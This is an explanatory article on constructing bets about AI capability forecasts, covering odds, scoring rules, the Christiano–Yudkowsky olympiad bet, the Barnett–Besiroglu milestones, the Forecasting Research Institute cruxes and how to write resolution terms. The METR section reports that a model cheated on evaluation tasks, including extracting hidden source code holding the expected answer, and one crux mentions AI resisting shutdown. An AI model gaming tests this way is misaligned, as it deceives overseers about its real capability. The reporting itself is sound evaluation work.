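# Designing bets on AI capability predictions: questions, odds, variance and stakes

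## The parts of a bet on AI capabilities

A bet on AI capabilities is an agreement between two people who disagree about what AI systems will be able to do by some date. They write down a claim that will turn out true or false, and each puts up a stake. When the date arrives, whoever was wrong forfeits their stake. The stake is usually money, but it can also be points, a donation or a public admission of error. People who argue about the speed of AI progress make such bets fairly often. The wiki page *Betting* on LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing betting culture, lists several. In May 2023, the user azsantosk staked $500 on an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2026.

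The main use of a bet is to make a claim precise. "AI will advance quickly" is compatible with almost any future, so someone who wants to bet on it has to say how quickly, by what measure and by when. A bet also makes overstatement cost money. The economist Alex Tabarrok called it a tax on bullshit, and his fellow economist Bryan Caplan wants scholars to pay the tax as well as pundits. A bet also leaves a record, so neither side can later misremember its prediction as more sensible than it was. According to LessWrong, losing even a small bet hurts enough to make people more careful about their next forecast. This is plausible, but it is based on folk psychology and not on a measured effect.

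### The index and two forecasters

The example here uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that the research institute Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Any one benchmark stops being useful once the best models get nearly everything right. Epoch avoids this problem by fitting all the results together. Because models take overlapping sets of tests, Epoch can estimate which tests are harder and give more weight to good results on them. The units are arbitrary. Epoch set the scale by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and 150 to GPT-5 (August 2025). The scale has no maximum, which makes it convenient for bets on future models.

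Two fictional people, Ana and Ben, disagree about the highest ECI score that any model will hold at the end of 2027. Ana's median is 190, so she thinks the score is as likely to land above 190 as below it. Ben's median is 182. Both forecasts are normal (bell-shaped) distributions with a standard deviation of 8 points, so each person gives about a two-thirds chance that the score will fall within 8 points of their median.

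Ana and Ben start from a frontier of 167 in September 2026, the month in which OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and other estimates are nearer 15. Sixteen more months at that pace would bring it to 186 or 187, roughly halfway between the two medians. Ana's median requires about 17 points a year and Ben's about 11. Both forecasts are reasonable, because the pace has changed before. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration to April 2024. Ana can expect another such acceleration, and Ben can expect that one to fade.

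When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon that METR, an evaluation organisation, measures for AI models. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a given success rate. If that relation still held, the 8-point gap between Ana and Ben would mean they differ by about a factor of three on the length of task the best model can manage.

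Sources differ slightly on the latest figure. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives Astra 166 rather than the 167 used in the example, with Claude Fable 5.1 second at 164. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, names two newer models as the leaders, so the frontier has probably moved up since. Small differences between scores arise because Epoch refits the whole model when new results arrive, which changes old scores. In one Epoch table, Gemini 3 Pro leads GPT-5.2 by 153.99 to 152.03, but in a later one GPT-5.2 leads by 153.31 to 153.06.

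Hong also reports that she and her colleagues tried six models, including the two leaders on the index, on Epoch's own work tasks, and none met the standard they set for an employee. So a bet on the ECI is a bet on benchmark performance, and Ana could win it and still be wrong about how AI will affect people's jobs.

### From claim to payment

A first version of their bet might look like this.

| Part | Ana and Ben's version |
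|---|---|
| Claim | The highest ECI score will be 190 or more |
| Probabilities | Ana 50%, Ben 16% |
| Odds | 3:1 against |
| Stakes | Ana $100, Ben $300 |
| Deadline | 31 December 2027 |
| Resolution criteria | The general ECI in Epoch's public table on the deadline, without rounding |
| Judge | A mutual friend, for cases that the criteria do not cover |
| Payment | Bank transfer within 30 days |

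The claim and the resolution criteria are easy to confuse. The claim is what Ana and Ben disagree about, stated briefly enough to say aloud. The criteria are the written rules that decide who has won, and they have to cover things nobody was arguing about, such as a refit in January 2028 that lowers a December score from 190.2 to 189.7. They also have to specify which index the bet uses, because Epoch publishes separate versions for mathematics and software engineering. By Lee's figures, Astra leads in mathematics and Fable 5.1 leads in software engineering. The judge decides any case the rules don't cover.

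Ana and Ben could bet without telling each other their probabilities, but they would lose information. Ana's acceptance of these odds shows only that her probability is above 25%, and Ben's shows only that his is below 25%. Someone looking back in 2028 could not tell whether Ana's probability had been 30% or 95%.

### Odds, probabilities and expected gain

Odds are the ratio of what the two sides put up. At 3:1 against, the person who bets that the event will not happen risks three dollars for every dollar from the person who bets that it will. The implied probability, at which neither side expects to gain, is the believer's share of the pot:

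implied probability = believer's stake ÷ (believer's stake + doubter's stake) = 100 ÷ (100 + 300) = 25%

Conversely, a probability p corresponds to odds of (1 − p)/p to 1 against. A probability of 20% gives 4:1. Ana's 50% gives 1:1, and Ben's 16% (more exactly 15.9%) gives about 5.3:1. Any odds between those two look favourable to both of them, and they can bargain over where in that range to settle.

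Writing down both amounts as well as the ratio makes a bet harder to misread. In April 2025 the LessWrong user Remmelt offered a $25,000 bet "at 1:7 odds" on whether an AI market crash would come within a year. The ratio implies a one-in-eight chance for one outcome and seven in eight for the other, and a hurried reader can easily mix up which is which.

The expected gain is what a bettor would win on average if their own probabilities were right. For Ana it is

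0.50 × $300 − 0.50 × $100 = $100

and for Ben

0.841 × $100 − 0.159 × $300 = $36 or so.

Both bettors expect to profit because each uses their own probabilities. Every dollar that one wins comes from the other, so at least one of them is wrong to expect a profit.

### Accept the bet or change your mind

Suppose Ana says 50% in conversation, Ben offers her the bet above, and she declines. By her own estimate, she has turned down an expected gain of $100. A general rule from LessWrong is that one should either accept a proposed bet, because it makes money in expectation, or revise one's beliefs until the bet no longer looks profitable. On this view, Ana's refusal suggests that she doesn't believe 50%, and perhaps never did. She may have said it because it sounded bold.

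There are other reasons to refuse, however, and some of them are good.

Ben may know more than Ana does. If he works at an AI company and has seen results for unreleased models, his eagerness to bet is evidence that the score will stay under 190. Suppose Ana thinks he is three times as likely to offer this bet if the score will stay under 190 as he is if it will reach 190. Her odds that it will reach 190 then fall from even to 1:3, a probability of 25%, and the bet is worth nothing to her. This may not be an exception to the rule, since Ana has changed her mind as the rule requires. But the rule can't require her to bet on the probability she held before Ben made his offer.

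She may also dislike risk. If the stakes were a thousand times larger, Ben would be putting up $300,000 with what he thinks is a 16% chance of losing it. Most people would refuse that bet even if they fully believed their forecast. But risk aversion is mostly a reason to bet less, and only rarely a reason not to bet at all.

LessWrong lists doubt about payment as a practical exception, and this doubt affects the two sides unequally. Ana risks $100 to win $300, so if she would always pay her own losses, she breaks even when the chance that Ben will pay is only one in three. Ben risks $300 to win $100, so he needs Ana to pay about 57% of the time to break even.

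The trouble of arranging a bet can also use up the expected gain. Ben expects to gain $36. If he has to lock up $300 for fifteen months when it could have earned 4% a year, he loses about $15 in interest, and an hour spent on the wording may well be worth the remaining $21 to him. Small stakes make this problem worse, even though they solve the problem of risk aversion. Many pairs of people who really disagree will find no sum that is both comfortable to lose and worth the paperwork.

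So refusing a bet is weaker evidence about someone's sincerity than betting enthusiasts tend to assume. The evidence is strongest when the stake is modest, the terms have already been offered, and the other side has no private information.

### Scoring a forecast

A bet has a winner, but it gives neither forecast a mark. Forecasters use other tools for that.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If Ana is well calibrated, about 70% of the events to which she gives a 70% chance happen. One bet can't establish this. Calibration is also only part of forecasting skill. Someone who gives the average chance of rain every day is well calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

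The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the index reaches 190, Ana scores (1 − 0.50)² = 0.25 and Ben scores (1 − 0.159)² = 0.71. If it falls short, Ana scores 0.25 again and Ben scores 0.03.

A proper scoring rule is one under which stating your true probability gives you the best expected score. The Brier score is proper. If you believe p and state q, your expected score is

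p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

and since you can't change the second term, the best you can do is to set q equal to p. Leaving out the squaring would spoil this. With the plain difference as the score, someone who believed 70% would do best to say 100%.

This formula also gives the variance of a bet whose side is chosen at random. In the essay on bets as a tax, Tabarrok proposed that the *New York Times* stake part of the salary of Nate Silver, its election forecaster at the time, at the odds that Silver's own model implied. The newspaper would choose his side at random and tell him which one only after the election, so the bet would give him no reason to hope for a particular result. Tabarrok added that it would make Silver very interested in accuracy, but the money gives him a reason to be accurate only if he dislikes risk. Because the side is random, his average gain is zero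 whatever probability he states. His forecast does affect how widely the gain varies. For a pot of one dollar, the variance is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², the expected Brier score, and an honest forecast makes it as small as possible.

### Two meanings of variance

People who design bets often say that they want less variance, and they can mean either of two things.

Payoff variance is how widely the money won or lost is spread around its expected value, and it matters to anyone who minds losing money. By Ana's probabilities, she has equal chances of gaining $300 and losing $100, so the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of her payoff is $200. By Ben's probabilities, his is about $146.

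The other is evidential noise, the part of the result that comes from luck rather than from who forecast better. Ana gave the event a 50% chance and Ben gave it 16%, so even if Ben's forecast is exactly right, Ana wins about one time in six. An onlooker who starts out thinking the two forecasts are equally likely to be right should put about 76% on Ana's if she wins, and about 63% on Ben's if he wins. Either result is only modest evidence after a wait of more than a year.

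Financial variance and evidential noise can change separately. If Ana and Ben raise the stakes tenfold, Ana's standard deviation goes from $200 to $2,000, but the onlooker learns no more from the result. If Ana passes half of her bet to a friend, her standard deviation halves and the result is just as informative. To reduce the evidential noise, Ana and Ben would have to change what they bet on or bet on more things.

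Some of that noise is unrelated to AI progress. Epoch AI gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 162.48 with a 90% interval from 159.33 to 165.76, more than six points wide. If the top score at the end of 2027 is about as uncertain, the difference between 189.6 and 190.4 will mean almost nothing, but it will determine whether Ana pays Ben $100 or Ben pays Ana $300.

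## Choosing a question on which two forecasters differ

Ana and Ben have an easy case because they disagree about how fast AI models will improve, and a public index measures something close to that. Most people who argue about AI disagree about larger, more distant questions, such as whether machines will do most office work by 2040, so they have to find a nearer event to bet on. Finding one can take more work than the bet itself, and they often fail.

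To find a question, two forecasters can each list events of the next few years that their own view makes more likely than the other's does. Both then put a probability on every event in both lists. They drop the events on which their probabilities are close, those whose outcome wouldn't change either person's view on the larger question, and those that resolve too late to be useful. Before anyone offers money, they look up the recent trend in the relevant measure, because the data may change a probability given from memory.

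Suppose the larger disagreement between Ana and Ben is about whether AI systems will do most of the work of AI research by the end of 2030. Ana gives this 60% and Ben gives it 20%. Their combined list might look like this.

| Candidate event | Ana | Ben | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ECI score of 190 or more at the end of 2027 | 50% | 16% | Keep |
| Top ECI score of 170 or more at the end of 2027 | 99% | 93% | Drop: they nearly agree |
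| A novel written by AI wins a major prize by the end of 2027 | 15% | 3% | Drop: no bearing on AI research |
| World output grows by 10% in some year before 2040 | 55% | 15% | Drop: too late |

### Christiano and Yudkowsky look for a bet

In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, spent many hours looking for something to bet on, and their search is recorded almost word for word. They began on 14 September by discussing Christiano's essay *Takeoff Speeds*. In the field, "takeoff" means the transition from AI of modest importance to AI that transforms the world. Christiano expected AI to grow as other large industries have, with years of rising economic effects before it became powerful enough to threaten humanity. Yudkowsky thought it could go from having a small economic effect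 to overwhelming human civilisation with little in between.

Christiano and Yudkowsky needed to bet on something that would resolve sooner than world output, the obvious subject. Christiano thought it more likely than Yudkowsky did that output would double within some four-year period before the world ended. When he tried to sketch a bet on this in the comments on his post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), he found that Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was ending. Christiano would then have to pay just before the end, on somewhat arbitrary conditions.

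Ajeya Cotra, who forecast AI progress at the funder Open Philanthropy, proposed a bet on a basket of benchmarks in her transcript with Christiano and Yudkowsky. They would bet on whether performance would rise faster than the existing trend on more than an agreed number of the benchmarks within two or three years. Yudkowsky expected this to fail because he and Christiano would consult the same graphs. He imagined pointing to a trend he thought of as his own, the shrinking time between AI matching humans at a task and far surpassing them, and Christiano saying that he would follow that trend too. He also expected benchmark trends to continue, partly because developers aim at benchmarks. A human's sense of how intelligent a system is would be harder to fool but much harder to bet on.

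Yudkowsky then offered events that would make him think he was living in Christiano's world, such as a company spending $10 trillion to train a single model or ordinary good programmers earning $20 million a year. Christiano's view did not require either to happen soon, so Yudkowsky could lose on them but had no way to win. Christiano later explained that he did not expect them either. He thought humanity would face the main danger from AI before anyone spent $10 trillion on one model.

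A proposal about mathematics did produce a wide gap. Christiano gave one chance in three to a machine proving the Riemann Hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, before world growth reached a sustained 7% a year. He guessed that Yudkowsky's figure was above 90%. But Yudkowsky was confident mainly that the world would end before growth got that high, so the gap had little to do with mathematics. He put the chance of a machine proof before the end of the world at perhaps 65% if there was a lot of time left and 40% if there were only five years. He also worried that growth could reach 7% for reasons unrelated to AI. Christiano added that a machine proof wouldn't much surprise him. Two people can differ sharply on a question of the form "A before B" when they disagree only about B.

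The most promising proposal concerned large gains from single ideas. Christiano said he would be surprised if a clever innovation helped more than spending four times as much on computing power. Yudkowsky asked whether the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, had helped that much when it appeared. Christiano read the original paper as showing that it cut the computing power needed by a factor of about 100 for English–German translation and 10 for English–French. He counted this against his own view, but still predicted that such jumps would become rarer as fields grew. He said it would count significantly against him if the AI company DeepMind beat Google Brain, another Google laboratory, by a factor of ten on translation the next year.

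Yudkowsky tested this with an invented case in which DeepMind releases an excellent translation program in 2023. A graph shows it matching the previous best with a twelfth of the computing power, but the comparison is with a year-old method. He asked who would have won. Christiano wanted to know how good Google's translation was by then and whether the new program had a real market. Both expected actual results to be harder to compare than the invented ones, and Yudkowsky doubted that companies would publish the data. So although they agreed on what would surprise Christiano, they couldn't turn it into a bet.

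The two men explained the failures differently. Yudkowsky thought that both their views fitted the present world, so both men would answer near-term questions by ordinary forecasting from ordinary data. They disagreed about the final stage, and he wanted to start there and work backwards before trying to bet. He compared powerful AI to the Wright brothers' aeroplane, which one day flew. Grand theories about the history of travel would not have helped people at the time much in predicting that. Christiano was annoyed by repeated remarks that reality surprises people like him. He said that if his way of reasoning was that bad, Yudkowsky should be able to name a future case where it would fail, and bet on it. Christiano accepted that they might agree about everything observable until the end, but then Yudkowsky couldn't claim that the evidence had already refuted Christiano's view. In the earlier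 published conversation with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano had also suggested that they first settle their differences about how past technologies developed.

Christiano has the better argument about track records. Someone who expects more surprises than other people do can test that view without having to predict the next surprise. They can spread their probability more widely and bet against confident forecasts at long odds, and over many bets the difference should show in their results. But this requires confident forecasts to bet against, and Yudkowsky was right that Christiano's near-term forecasts were mostly ones any careful forecaster might make.

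### The olympiad bet

They did find a bet on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest of six hard problems for secondary-school students. The question was whether, in any year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before that year's contest could win gold under the contest's time limits. Christiano thought this very unlikely, and Yudkowsky thought it only fairly unlikely. An existing competition, the IMO Grand Challenge, also required developers to make their AI open-source. Yudkowsky called that requirement a foolish obstacle, since he was predicting what the technology could do and not what companies would release, and they left it out of their bet.

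Christiano's first estimate was below 4%. He then looked up past problems and medal thresholds, and found that solving four of the six problems was enough for gold in some years. Some of the problems also suited a machine that could work through long algebra. He raised his estimate to 8% for gold and kept 4% for a machine solving the hardest problem of the year. Yudkowsky, who had spent less time on the question, said at least 16%, which Christiano recorded as 16%.

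Christiano wrote in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%. It would also raise his probability of a "hard", or very abrupt, takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%, because it would suggest that engineering effort limits progress more than slow growth in model size does. He would also give Yudkowsky's other views somewhat more weight. He would make none of these changes for a silver or bronze medal.

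Christiano also said that the bet mostly tested an intuition about a field he had never worked in and had little bearing on deep facts about intelligence. In his view, it could not test the habit of extrapolating trends, because there was hardly a trend to extrapolate, or whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because few people had been working on machine proofs. He thought many other questions did bear on these matters, but he and Yudkowsky had not found one on which they disagreed.

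One reader raised another weakness in the comments, believing that most people in deep learning would give a figure even higher than 16%. If so, a win for Yudkowsky would be little evidence for his unusual views about takeoff, because ordinary opinion in the field would have won too. Christiano admitted that this made him uneasy, and said he would have preferred a question on which Yudkowsky held the more contrarian position. Two people choosing a question should probably ask what a well-informed outsider would say, because if the outsider agrees with one of them, that person's win is weak evidence for whatever is distinctive in their view.

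In July 2025 OpenAI and Google reported gold-medal results. Some readers weren't sure at first that OpenAI's announcement met the standard of the bet. On Manifold, a site for betting with play money, the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* jumped to 93% and later resolved to yes, which Christiano confirmed. One commenter remarked that by then it was hard to remember which models of the world had produced the disagreement. The connection between the bet and the dispute had become unclear in under four years, even though Christiano had recorded his updates with unusual care.

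### The seven milestones

In the spring of 2022, a LessWrong post gave a better than 30% chance that extremely dangerous AI was only three to seven years away, and urged leaders of the effective altruism movement to raise the alarm. The forecasters Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu replied with *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* (2022), in which they listed seven milestones and offered to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one would be met. They offered 1:1 odds for the period up to 1 January 2026 and wanted 3:1 odds for the period up to 1 January 2030, with the other side putting up the larger stake. Since long bets give weak incentives, they were also willing to use a series of two-year contracts.

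The second column here gives Barnett's later thoughts on each milestone.

| Milestone | What Barnett thought afterwards |
|---|---|
| Over 80% in every subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | Guessing gives 25%, and the trend pointed above 90% within a few years |
| A training run of over 10³⁰ operations, or on hardware costing $1 billion at cloud prices | Computing power had been doubling every six months, and another 3.5 years of that would be enough |
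| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems needed only routine methods |
| Over 80% on the competition-level problems of APPS, a programming benchmark | Incorrect programs could pass the tests |
| Gold at the IMO | Christiano may have exaggerated the difficulty |
| A robot that handles the dishes reliably at close to human speed | The prediction was probably right |
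| Tesla's self-driving software making less than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most people drive well over 100,000 miles in their lives, so the bar was lower than it looked |

Critics noticed a problem with the odds before anyone had checked the benchmarks. To accept the 2026 bet, a person had to think it more than 50% likely that two or more milestones would be reached in time, and to accept the 2030 bet, more than 75% likely. But the post had put the probability of a different event at only a little over 30%. A reader could believe the post and still turn down both bets, and one commenter said that this was roughly their own position. To contradict a 30% claim directly, a sceptic has to bet on the same event at odds that someone who believes the claim would want to take, which means putting up more than $2.33 for each dollar from the other side.

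Barnett replied that the milestones fell well short of dangerous AI, so anyone who gave dangerous AI a 30% chance should give the milestones a much higher one. This argument holds only if the milestones come first. The original poster, who had by then retracted the post, didn't think they had to. The poster could imagine an AI that was extraordinarily good at writing software in a world where self-driving cars still didn't work, and in that world expected only the MMLU and APPS milestones with any confidence. The two therefore disagreed partly about the order of events, which a bet on dates could not settle.

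Two people accepted. Tomás B. staked $500 against $500 on 2026, and Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against $500 on 2030. Barnett said at the time that he expected to lose the 2030 bet. Offering it still made sense, because at those odds he would come out ahead on average as long as his chance of losing was under 75%. Onlookers who took the offer as a prediction of slow progress were therefore misreading it.

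The first strong evidence against Barnett's side came when an AI system did unexpectedly well on MATH. He then downloaded the problems and looked through them, which he had not done before offering the bet, and found that many were simple exercises. He also realised that the previous record, 6.9%, came from a version of GPT-2, a small and outdated model, so the low score was weak evidence of what current models could do. He cut his estimate of his chance of winning to about 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030. He conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December 2023, both more than two years before the earlier deadline.

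Barnett wrote that he was shocked at the poor reasoning behind almost every item. The form of the bet made those errors more expensive. Suppose each milestone had only a 25% chance and they were all independent. The chance that at most one would fall is then

0.75⁷ + 7 × 0.25 × 0.75⁶ ≈ 0.13 + 0.31 = 0.44

so Barnett and Besiroglu would lose more often than not, even though each milestone on its own looked unlikely. Real milestones tend to fall together, which makes this somewhat better for the doubters, but two soft benchmarks out of seven were still enough to sink them.

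Few people with short timelines had accepted the offer, though in hindsight its terms were generous. One reader wondered whether they believed what they said. Barnett thought that they, like him, had not looked closely at the benchmarks. He also thought the MATH result had shown mainly that MATH was easy, and he moved his median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) only a few years earlier. That conclusion is reasonable but also convenient for someone who is losing, and he would have been more convincing if he had written down beforehand what a loss would mean.

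### Measuring what a question is worth

Christiano and Yudkowsky used intuition to judge whether a question bore on their dispute. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to measure this. In April and May 2023 it ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out where they differ and what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the results.

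The institute recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The other two sceptics and all the concerned participants were experts in the subject. The two groups disagreed about how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. At the start, the median sceptic put the probability at 0.10% and the median concerned participant put it at 25%.

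Over eight weeks, participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and proposed "cruxes", which were questions whose answers should change someone's probability of catastrophe. These questions would usually resolve by 2030. For each crux, a participant estimated the probability that the event would happen, and the probability of catastrophe if it did and if it did not.

The Forecasting Research Institute used these numbers to calculate a question's value of information, or how much a person should expect to learn from the answer. Its code page has an example where the value is zero. Eve puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 3%. She gives a 15% chance to cyberattacks that kill or injure at least a hundred people before 2030, but she would still say 3% after such attacks. Eve would learn nothing about the chance of a catastrophe from the attacks, even though they are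 uncertain and dramatic.

The institute compared each question with an oracle that simply reveals whether the catastrophe will happen. For at least half of the participants in each group, some question was at least 5–10% as informative as the oracle. To see what this means, take the institute's example of a concerned person at 25%, who gives a crux a 20% chance. If it happens, their probability of catastrophe falls to 6.2%, and otherwise it rises to 29.7%. A standard measure of uncertainty, in bits, is

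H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Before the answer, the person's uncertainty is H(0.25) = 0.811 bits. Afterwards they expect it to be

0.2 × H(0.062) + 0.8 × H(0.297) = 0.769 bits

The question removes about 5% of the uncertainty, while the oracle would remove all of it. In the matching example for a sceptic, a crux with a 20% chance of happening moves their probability from 1% to 3.37% if it happens and 0.41% if it doesn't, which removes about 9% of the uncertainty. On Christiano's own figures for a hard takeoff, the olympiad question could be expected beforehand to remove only about 1% of his uncertainty, because he thought a gold medal so unlikely.

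A question can teach both sides something without bringing them closer together, so the institute also calculated a value of discrimination, which is how much the answer should narrow the gap between two people. Ana and Ben can show how this works. If the top ECI score reaches 190, Ana's probability that AI will do most AI research by 2030 goes up to 65%, and if it doesn't, hers goes down to 55%. Ben's goes up to 30% or down to about 18%. Seen by an onlooker whose probability of a 190 is halfway between theirs, the expected narrowing is

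half the gap on the near-term event × (Ana's swing + Ben's swing) = 0.17 × (10 + 12) ≈ 3.7 points

A swing is the difference between what the person would believe after a yes and after a no. The formula holds as long as Ana stays above Ben in both cases. On average, the bet should bring them from 40 points apart to about 36. The expected narrowing would have been zero if they had agreed on the chance of a 190, or if neither would have changed their mind. The first two tests in their procedure, for a wide gap and for bearing on the larger question, check the two quantities that the formula multiplies.

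The real participants did worse than that. The best crux for bringing the groups together was about the results of AI autonomy tests by METR, then called ARC Evals. The institute calculated that it would reduce the gap between the median pair by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48. Even this crux was worded so loosely that one reader couldn't tell whether an AI that resists being shut down "in the wild" would only have to copy itself between cloud providers or would have to break into secure computing clusters, which is much harder.

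Most of the disagreement about 2100 therefore did not come from different expectations about the 2020s, as far as these questions could detect. It did not come from a lack of effort either, since the median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. By the end, the median forecast for 2100 was 0.12% among the sceptics and 20% in the concerned group. Several participants who had changed their forecasts gave reasons unrelated to the discussion, such as policymakers' new attention to AI after GPT-4. The groups were much closer on a broader question with a longer horizon, the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being. The sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%.

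### Resolving soon or mattering more

Bettors can easily find questions that resolve soon or questions that matter, but it is harder to find questions that do both. This is partly because both sides need to have a prediction. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which reports a test from a collaboration between supporters of rival theories of consciousness, describes the same difficulty in choosing experiments. An experiment on which every theory makes a prediction may test something peripheral to all of them. A theory may also need extra assumptions to make a prediction, and its supporters can then blame a failure on those assumptions. The olympiad question had both problems. Neither man's view of takeoff depended on competition mathematics, and Christiano could lose without giving up much of what he believed.

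Still, a question can be a good one even if its result changes the forecasters' views only slightly. Scientists who test their disagreements directly also rarely convert each other. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey in which about 34% of participants said that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% said there had been no change, and 41% said it was complicated. Participants were describing themselves and their opponents, so the real amount of persuasion may be lower or higher. But most experiments don't settle a dispute as broad as one about the next seventy years, and a bettor who hopes that a single result will do so is likely to be disappointed.

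How long to wait depends on what the result is for. If Ana has to decide next year whether to change careers, a question that closes 4% of the gap by then is more useful to her than one that closes 30% in 2035. If she and Ben only want to know who understands AI better, they can wait, though they may forget why they disagreed. In either case, they should write down, next to their probabilities, what each of them would believe after a yes and after a no. This takes a few minutes and would have immediately revealed the problem with Eve's cyberattack question.

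One of the institute's most informative cruxes, for both groups, was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. The institute thought this probably had less to do with social pressure than with the surprising evidence it would take to change respected peers' minds. The question is an odd subject for a bet, since the participants could influence the result, but unlike a list of benchmarks, it covers evidence that nobody has thought of yet. Most of the institute's other questions will resolve in 2030. The institute has left open how far people should then trust the more accurate group's forecasts for 2100.

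## Writing terms that can be settled

Once two forecasters have found a question, they have to write it down precisely enough that someone who never heard them argue could name the winner. One-line claims are rarely this precise, and people tend to notice the gaps when one side is about to lose. For example, "An AI will pass the exam" doesn't specify which AI, which exam, how many attempts it gets or who marks the answers.

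Four public bets show how people have filled them. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of generative AI, made one in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had just left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the bet's ten tasks, from following the plot of a film to making a Nobel-calibre discovery. Bryan Caplan bet Matthew Barnett, one of the two forecasters behind the seven milestones, that AI would not get As on Caplan's own economics exams. *AI Bet!* gives the full terms. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, bet a reader called Vitor in June 2022 that image generators would soon master compositionality, which means combining the parts of a description correctly. His post *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* sets out the terms and the result. The fourth is azsantosk's $500 olympiad bet with Michael Vassar.

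| | Marcus–Brundage | Caplan–Barnett | Alexander–Vitor | azsantosk–Vassar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What AI must do | 8 of 10 tasks | Get an A or A− on 5 of Caplan's 6 latest midterms | Draw 3 of 5 described scenes correctly | Win gold at the latest olympiad |
| Deadline | End of 2027 | 30 January 2029 | 1 June 2025 | 2026 |
| Which AI | Any, at modest cost, but not ten separate systems | One that Barnett picks, one attempt per exam | The best image model, which Alexander picks, ten images per scene | Any, open-source or not |
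| Who decides | A panel that both men agree on | Caplan marks, Alex Tabarrok hears appeals | The writer Gwern, if the two disagree | The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, if the two disagree |
| Stakes | Brundage $20,000, Marcus $2,000, both to charity | $500 each, Barnett's paid in advance | $100 each | $500 |

### The quantity and where to read it

The terms have to name a number and the place where it will appear. This can be difficult because one organisation can publish several numbers for the same thing. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its set of software tasks (METR, 2026). The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

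| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | – |

Suppose two people had bet on whether GPT-5.6 Sol would reach a time horizon of 24 hours "according to METR". The doubter would cite 11.3 hours and the believer 71 or 270, none of which METR considers a robust measurement. Adding "by METR's standard method" would have settled the bet in the doubter's favour. But the interval around that method's estimate runs from 5 to 40 hours, so the doubter would win without anyone knowing whether the model could do 24-hour tasks. The bettors could require the whole interval to lie above or below 24 hours, but with intervals this wide, most of their bets would end in a draw.

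Bettors should also ask who controls the source. OpenAI had to review and approve METR's post before publication. METR reports that it changed no conclusions as a result, but OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on private information. This is a small reason for someone betting on an OpenAI model to prefer a measure that the company cannot withhold.

### The edition and the date

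FrontierMath, also maintained by Epoch AI, is a set of mathematics problems that typically take a specialist hours and sometimes days. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It released a second version a month later. The changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. Tier 4, the hardest part, went from 50 problems to 43.

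The outcome of a bet on "the Tier 4 score" could now depend on which version of the problem set is used. A hypothetical model that solved 24 of the 50 original problems would score 48%. If all seven of the removed problems were among its failures and nothing else changed, its score would rise to 56% (24 of 43). A bet that it would reach 50% would then win instead of lose. Correcting the answer key can also change a score, since a model's correct answer may have been marked wrong.

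The obvious remedy is to name the edition in the terms, and Epoch AI has kept the first edition available. But new models may never be tested on an edition that its own publisher considers faulty, which would leave the bettors without a score to settle the bet. If they use the latest edition instead, they will have a score but also accept changes that neither of them forecast. Naming a fixed edition is probably better for a bet of a few months, and using the latest one is probably better for a bet of several years.

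A bet can also be about the score on a certain day or about whether the score reaches some level by that day. The word "by" favors the believer when the measure is noisy, because a single high reading wins the bet. If both sides gave their probabilities for a score on a single day, the terms shouldn't say "by".

### Which systems count

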